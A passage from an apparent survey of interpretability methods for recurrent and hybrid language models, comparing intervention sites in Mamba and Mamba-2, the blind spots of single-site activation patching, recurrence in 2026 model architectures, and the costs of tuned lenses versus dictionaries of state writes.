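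A stricter control silenced other units with large gate activations. Mamba-2 still retrieved the fact every time, so large activations alone don't explain why its start specialists matter. Mamba failed every time, so the probe's set is not the only important one in Mamba either, as in Mamba-2. Jiang and Zhang describe the localisation as simpler in Mamba, but they did not repeat the comparison of overlapping sets on that model.

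### Acting on the gate, the write, the state or the output

If start specialists matter because their gates open at boundary tokens, changing the step size should do much of the damage that silencing them does. Jiang and Zhang kept the units fixed and changed only the place of intervention. These are the rises in loss, in nats, after the start token and at newlines:

| Model | Step size, or its token-dependent part, set to zero | Step size set to a median value | Output silenced |
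|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | 3.02 / 0.93 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 1.15 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 1.71 / 0.03 | 0.39 / 3.03 | 1.87 / 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | 0.10 / −0.08 | 0.09 / −0.03 | 1.49 / 3.74 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 1.73 / 7.32 |

In Mamba-2, changing the step size in these heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads are important, but apparently not because their gates respond to boundary tokens. Silencing a head also removes any computation it does that is unrelated to boundaries.

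The contrast with Mamba is partly an artefact of the different interventions. In Mamba, Jiang and Zhang set the whole step size to zero, so the channel wrote nothing and its recurrence produced no output, which is almost the same as silencing the channel. In Mamba-2, they removed only the part that depends on the token and left a learned constant, so the heads kept writing. The median values allow a fairer comparison, and they show a much smaller gap after the start token.

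The place of intervention matters in a gated layer, as a small example shows. Suppose a one-number state holds 4 when a newline arrives. The newline's input is 1 and its step size is 2, so the decay is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ and the write is 2. The layer reads the state with weight 1 and multiplies the result by an output gate of 0.5.

| Intervention at the newline | State afterwards | Output at the newline |
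|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54 | 1.27 |
| Lower the step size from 2 to 0.5 | 2.93 | 1.46 |
| Remove the write but keep the decay | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Set the state to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Set the output to zero | 2.54 | 0 |

Lowering the step size has little effect because the layer writes less to the state but also forgets less of it, and the two changes nearly cancel. Setting the output to zero removes the layer's contribution at this token, but later tokens can still read the state. An attention head also has several places to intervene, but none of them makes one token erase what the head has stored about another.

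Mamba-2's gates can matter. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a name, then a long phonebook in which to find that person's number. Accuracy rose sharply when the word "target" came before the right entry. The team recorded the step sizes at the number's ten digits in the marked version and inserted them into the unmarked one. This nearly closed the accuracy gap, and the reverse swap removed the marker's benefit.

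Yarden and colleagues changed the gates of every head at the ten tokens that held the answer, while Jiang and Zhang changed a small share of heads and measured the loss near boundaries. The two studies would be easier to compare if Jiang and Zhang had reported changing only the step size in their own retrieval test.

Yarden and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell from the residual stream that an entry was relevant several layers before the gates reflected it, so probing alone would have misled them about the gates. For the state, *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) reports that the entries that carry the signal change with the input, so a label based on one text may not hold for another.

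### What patching one site at a time can miss

Even with the right site, a single patch can't show how two components work together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, worked out which interactions it can miss. Suppose component A feeds component B, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their outputs. Patching A changes $a$, and B responds by moving to some value $e(a)$. Patching B changes $b$ while $a$ stays at its normal value $a_0$. Now consider the term

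$$g(a,b) = (a - a_0)\,(b - e(a))$$

The term $g$ is zero in both experiments, so two explanations that differ only by a multiple of $g$ fit all the single-site data equally well. Their predictions differ when A and B change together. For example, with $a_0 = 0$ and $e(a) = a$, patching A to 1 and B to 3 at once gives $g = 1 \times (3 - 1) = 2$.

Kadu and colleagues considered explanations that are polynomials in $a$ and $b$. What single-site patching can miss then depends on the connection from A to B:

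| Connection | Lowest degree of an interaction that single-site patching can miss |
|---|---|
| Affine (a multiple plus a constant) | 2 |
| Normalisation | 5 |
| Softmax | None |
| Gated | None |

A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients. With an affine connection, single-site patching supplies seven independent constraints, which leaves three of the ten degrees of freedom (30 per cent) undetermined. With five sites instead of two, 71.4 per cent are undetermined.

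The result for gated connections offers limited reassurance, because the term $g$ exists for gates too, although it isn't a polynomial there. The affine case also applies inside a recurrent layer because, with the gates held fixed, the state at one token is an affine function of the state at an earlier token. Patching states one position at a time can therefore miss even a simple product.

Kadu and colleagues then patched pairs of attention outputs, but no recurrent state, in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. No cubic interaction was completely invisible, because real activations scatter around any fitted curve. But in 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites changed together. In 180 runs, this advantage exceeded that of 95 per cent of random directions. These figures measure what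 an experiment could detect, not whether the models contain such interactions.

A direct test needs four outputs. With $Y(u,v)$ for the output when A takes the value $u$ and B takes $v$, and 0 for the normal value of either, the interaction is

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

If $T$ is zero, B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. For two groups of heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, $T$ was typically 2.62 per cent of the downstream head's effect, although the largest value in a typical run was 17.4 per cent. In a gated layer, $T$ can be the whole effect, because the layer multiplies the recurrence's output by the gate.

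### Which problems transformers share

Interactions also distort patching in transformers. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied the same GPT-2 circuit. Restoring one head that copies the answer's name raised the score by 2.58 in a corrupted run, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the score by only 0.29. In GPT-2 medium, the head rankings from the two directions of patching had a correlation of only 0.15. The two directions agreed almost perfectly on a task whose clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word. The small interaction that Kadu and colleagues measured doesn't contradict this, because they tested specific pairs of heads rather than one head against the rest of the model.

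Non-unique explanations also occur outside Mamba. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits for the same behaviour in small networks, and several interpretations of a single circuit. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from another input.

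Jiang and Zhang suspect that Mamba-2 has an additional problem because all channels in a head share one step size. In four Pythia transformers, silencing the heads that attended to the start token also raised the loss, but dual heads were rare and had almost no effect. Grouping Mamba's channels at random did not reproduce Mamba-2's pattern, which fits Jiang and Zhang's explanation. But the models also differ in head size, state size and training data. Gated DeltaNet also has one decay per head, so it would be a useful further test.

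### Checks for a claimed circuit

1. Select the components in a second way, then silence the shared ones and each remainder separately. This took Jiang and Zhang only a few extra runs.
2. Compare the result with many random sets of the same size, and with a set matched for activation strength.
3. In a recurrent layer, change the step size, write, state and output separately. Make sure that an intervention with the same name does the same thing in each model.
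4. Patch in both directions, from clean to corrupted and from corrupted to clean.
5. If a claim involves two components, measure all four combinations. Repeat the runs with a different batch size to estimate rounding error, which was too large for Kadu and colleagues to compare their heads with controls.
6. Repeat the main test on a different kind of text without reselecting the components.

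## Whether to build tools for one architecture or for many

With each new kind of recurrent layer, interpretability researchers have to decide where to spend their time. They can build tools that need only a residual stream and gradients, hoping these will still work when the architecture changes. They can fit tools to one layer's own operations, such as how Gated DeltaNet writes to its state. Or they can keep studying transformers for as long as most models are transformers. The choice depends partly on how common recurrent layers have become and how long each design stays in use.

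### Recurrent layers in the models of 2026

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues 93 language models with published architectures that appeared between January and November 2026. Of these, 24 have recurrent layers, and all 24 are hybrids. Hybrids rose from 8 of 45 models in the first half of the year to 16 of 48 from July onwards, although four of those 16 are further-trained versions of other hybrids in the catalogue. Five of the 13 models with a trillion or more parameters are hybrids, including the largest, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion.

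Most models still have no recurrence, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.4 and Gemma 4. The catalogue is also one person's selection, and each model in it counts once, however many people use it.

The 24 hybrids use five kinds of recurrence:

| Recurrence | Models | Where it appears | Recurrent layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 8 | Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 and models based on them | 3 |
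| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | 7 | Kimi K3, Ling 3.0, one GLM model, one from Upstage | 3 to 7 |
| Mamba-2 | 6 | Nemotron 3 and a German-English model with the same design | About 4 to 5 |
| Lightning Attention | 2 | Ling 2.5 and its successor | 7 |
| Mamba-3 | 1 | Olala | About 4 |

KDA is closely related to Gated DeltaNet. It replaces Gated DeltaNet's single decay per head with a separate decay for each channel (Raschka, *hybrid attention*). Lightning Attention is another form of linear attention.

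Developers also switch architectures quickly. Ling models used Lightning Attention in April and KDA in August. GLM-5 used only attention in February. A GLM model released in August replaced most of its attention layers with KDA, but GLM-5.4 used only attention again in November. If a tool supports only one recurrence, the main model family it was built to study could drop that recurrence within a year.

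None of these counts covers closed models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that many leading models are available only through an API, which gives outside researchers no access to weights or activations. So they can't check whether such a model has recurrent layers, and couldn't apply most of these tools to it if it did. Interpretability teams inside the companies know which architectures they have to study, so they face a different decision.

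### The case for general tools

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, argues that future frontier models may not use today's architectures, so researchers may need to look for universal approaches. It distinguishes whether a method works on a new architecture from whether the conclusions drawn from the old one still hold there. For example, activation patching worked on Arora and colleagues' small Mamba models, but it revealed a different mechanism from the transformer's.

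Sharma and colleagues expect the tools they adapted to Mamba to remain useful as architectures evolve. They also conjecture that left-to-right prediction itself produces localised recall. If so, future left-to-right models should also retrieve facts at the end of the subject's name, whatever kind of layers they use.

Researchers can test this prediction on the many new hybrids. The conjecture would be wrong if a left-to-right model recalled facts well without any strong effect at the subject's last token. Finding the effect would be weaker support, since models trained to fill in masked text show it too. Even if the conjecture is correct, it concerns only where recall happens, so researchers couldn't use it to choose which matrix to edit in a model without MLPs.

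Testing tools on Mamba has scientific value even if few people use the model. Ideas such as features and circuits might describe neural networks in general, or they might reflect the design of the models in which researchers looked for them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this an open question and notes that circuit analysis has already carried over from convolutional image networks, where it began, to transformers. Mamba allows a controlled test because researchers can compare it with a transformer trained on the same text. But it shares the transformer's training task and residual stream, so success on Mamba mainly shows that an idea doesn't depend on softmax attention.

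Two papers from 2026 go further and predict which findings will transfer. Nagaraj and colleagues conclude from their feature comparison that circuit analysis, causal tracing and steering are likely to carry over to state-space models "with high fidelity", but that features of document structure and formatting need more caution. Their overlap scores were too low and their dictionaries too unequal in size to support such a strong conclusion.

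*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, where 1 means the same arrangement. Similarity was 0.875 before the layers where the models settle on an answer and 0.274 after them. The paper infers that findings about induction and factual recall should generalise across architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't.

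Induction is a poor example for this argument, because Mamba and transformers perform it differently even though many of their features match. Similar representations mainly suggest that a general tool will find interpretable features in both.

General tools are also built for a single residual stream, an assumption that is becoming less safe. At least nine of the 93 models in the catalogue, including DeepSeek V4, split the residual stream into parallel branches, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next does. Single-stream tools need adapting for these models, even those that mix tokens only with attention.

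### The case for architecture-specific tools

A general tool can give a clear but wrong answer because it doesn't examine the relevant part of the model. Lenses on Mamba-2's residual stream missed concepts that Wang and Reid found in the state, and knock-outs of Mamba's recurrence did not account for the convolution. A researcher could not tell from either result that something was missing.

Some questions also apply to only one type of model. Afendulev and colleagues could ask what each of a hybrid model's two memories supplies only because they treated the memories separately. The residual stream combines the results of both.

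*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists questions about recurrent states that work on transformers has not addressed: how models store and update information in the state, whether features overlap there as they do in residual vectors, and how to trace an effect through a series of updates. Young makes the most direct case for a specialized tool, arguing that testing a single write to the state requires a feature of the same shape.

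Sunku Mohan and colleagues argue that interpretability has brought few improvements to state-space models, even though researchers have developed many effective steering methods for transformers. They regard the success of hybrids as a further reason to work on the recurrent part. Their own remedy produces small and inconsistent gains, so it is weak evidence that specialised work will close this gap.

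### The case for staying with transformers

Researchers mostly show this preference in which models they study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* observes that the vast majority of work has covered convolutional image models, BERT-style text models and GPT-style text models. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, says the field has "coalesced around a particular interpretation of the Transformer architecture".

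A good reason to concentrate on one architecture is that methods improve faster when everyone tests them on the same models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built for this purpose, with one track for finding circuits and another for finding the features that carry a chosen variable. On the second track, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. If a method is still unproven on well-studied transformers, applying it to Mamba adds a second source of doubt to every result.

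The benchmark's four pretrained models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small, are all transformers. Mueller and colleagues chose them partly for their prominence in interpretability research, and acknowledge that any such set is incomplete. Choosing models this way tends to keep researchers focused on the ones they already study.

Extending the circuit track to Mamba would take more than adding a model. Its basic measure is how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ preserves:

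$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference between two answers, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. The benchmark calculates $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, then takes the area under the curve. The formula works for any graph, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's graph of whole Mamba layers has only 1,225 connections, so the smallest circuit would contain one. A transformer graph with separate heads is much finer, and that alone could explain a difference in scores. A fair comparison would need nodes of similar size in both models.

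The track for variables would be easier to extend, because its methods work on hidden vectors, which Mamba also has. The main software libraries still give little or no access to recurrent states, which is a further obstacle for both tracks.

Even transformers require architecture-specific work. According to *Qwen3.5*, a Hugging Face blog post on that model's release, every major Chinese laboratory handles attention in its own way. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that this variety matters for interpretability. Intervening on the most influential head flipped 43 to 63 per cent of answers in models where each head has its own keys and values, but 20 per cent where groups of heads share them.

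Patching results are also harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models, which now dominate the catalogue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that patching an activation can change which experts later layers select, so the measured effect combines the effect of the patched information with that of the changed routing.

### What a tuned lens and a dictionary of writes cost

Qwen3.5-0.8B allows a direct comparison between a general tool and a specific one. Eighteen of its 24 layers are recurrent, according to the model card quoted in Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models*.

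A tuned lens needs one matrix and one offset for each layer. Assuming a residual stream 1,024 entries wide, lenses for the whole model have

$$24 \times (1{,}024^2 + 1{,}024) \approx 25 \text{ million parameters}$$

Young's dictionaries each cover one head, and every recurrent layer has 16. Covering all of them takes 18 × 16 = 288 dictionaries, each with 2,048 entries of 256 numbers:

$$288 \times 2{,}048 \times 256 \approx 151 \text{ million parameters}$$

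This leaves out the encoders, which would add more. Young's experiments on this model covered three layers, or 48 heads.

The training examples also differ in size. One head's state has 16,384 entries, 16 times as many as the residual vector. Training a lens takes a lot of compute for a different reason, which is that it compares the lens's predictions with the model's over the whole vocabulary, about 248,000 tokens in recent Qwen models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes reducing this compute by scoring only tokens sampled from the model's own predictions. This gives an unbiased estimate, whereas scoring only the most likely tokens doesn't. The paper also warns that a full set of lenses for every component, with six per layer and two more, approaches half the size of the model.

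| | Tuned lens | Dictionary of state writes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts to train | 24 | 288 |
| Parameters | 25 million | 151 million, without encoders |
| Introduced | 2023 | 2026 |
| Models tested | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Pythia, LLaMA, Mamba, Mamba-2, RWKV-4 | Qwen3.5, DeltaNet, Mamba-2, RWKV-7 |
| Main failure | Needs normalisation only at each block's input | Replacement no better than chance in Qwen3.5-4B |

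A method can stay useful for longer than any one trained instance of it. The tuned lens has used the same formula since 2023 on several families of transformer and three kinds of recurrent model. A trained lens can also keep working after small changes to its model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that a lens trained for LLaMA 13B still worked well on Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of that model.

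A trained dictionary is less stable, since retraining it from another random seed reproduces fewer than 1 per cent of its entries. The method may also work less well on larger models. The entries that most resemble writes had a typical similarity to the model's actual writes of 0.262 at 0.8 billion parameters, 0.152 at 4 billion and 0.085 at 27 billion.

The method might stay useful for longer than the turnover in architectures suggests. Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Mamba-2, which together account for 21 of the 24 hybrids in Raschka's catalogue, all write rank-one matrices, so a dictionary with rank-one entries could be trained on any of them. Other parts of the method would need changing for each design. For KDA, for instance, Young's formula for the effect on a logit would need a separate survival factor for each channel.

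On these figures, the lens is the better tool to build first, but it can't test what a single write does. That test doesn't always need a specialised dictionary. In Young's replacement test on Gated DeltaNet, an ordinary sparse autoencoder did just as well as a specialised one. Wang and Reid's state lens is also a general method applied to the state, since it needs only gradients with respect to it. In both cases, getting access to the state was the step that depended most on the architecture, and hooks for that would serve many tools.
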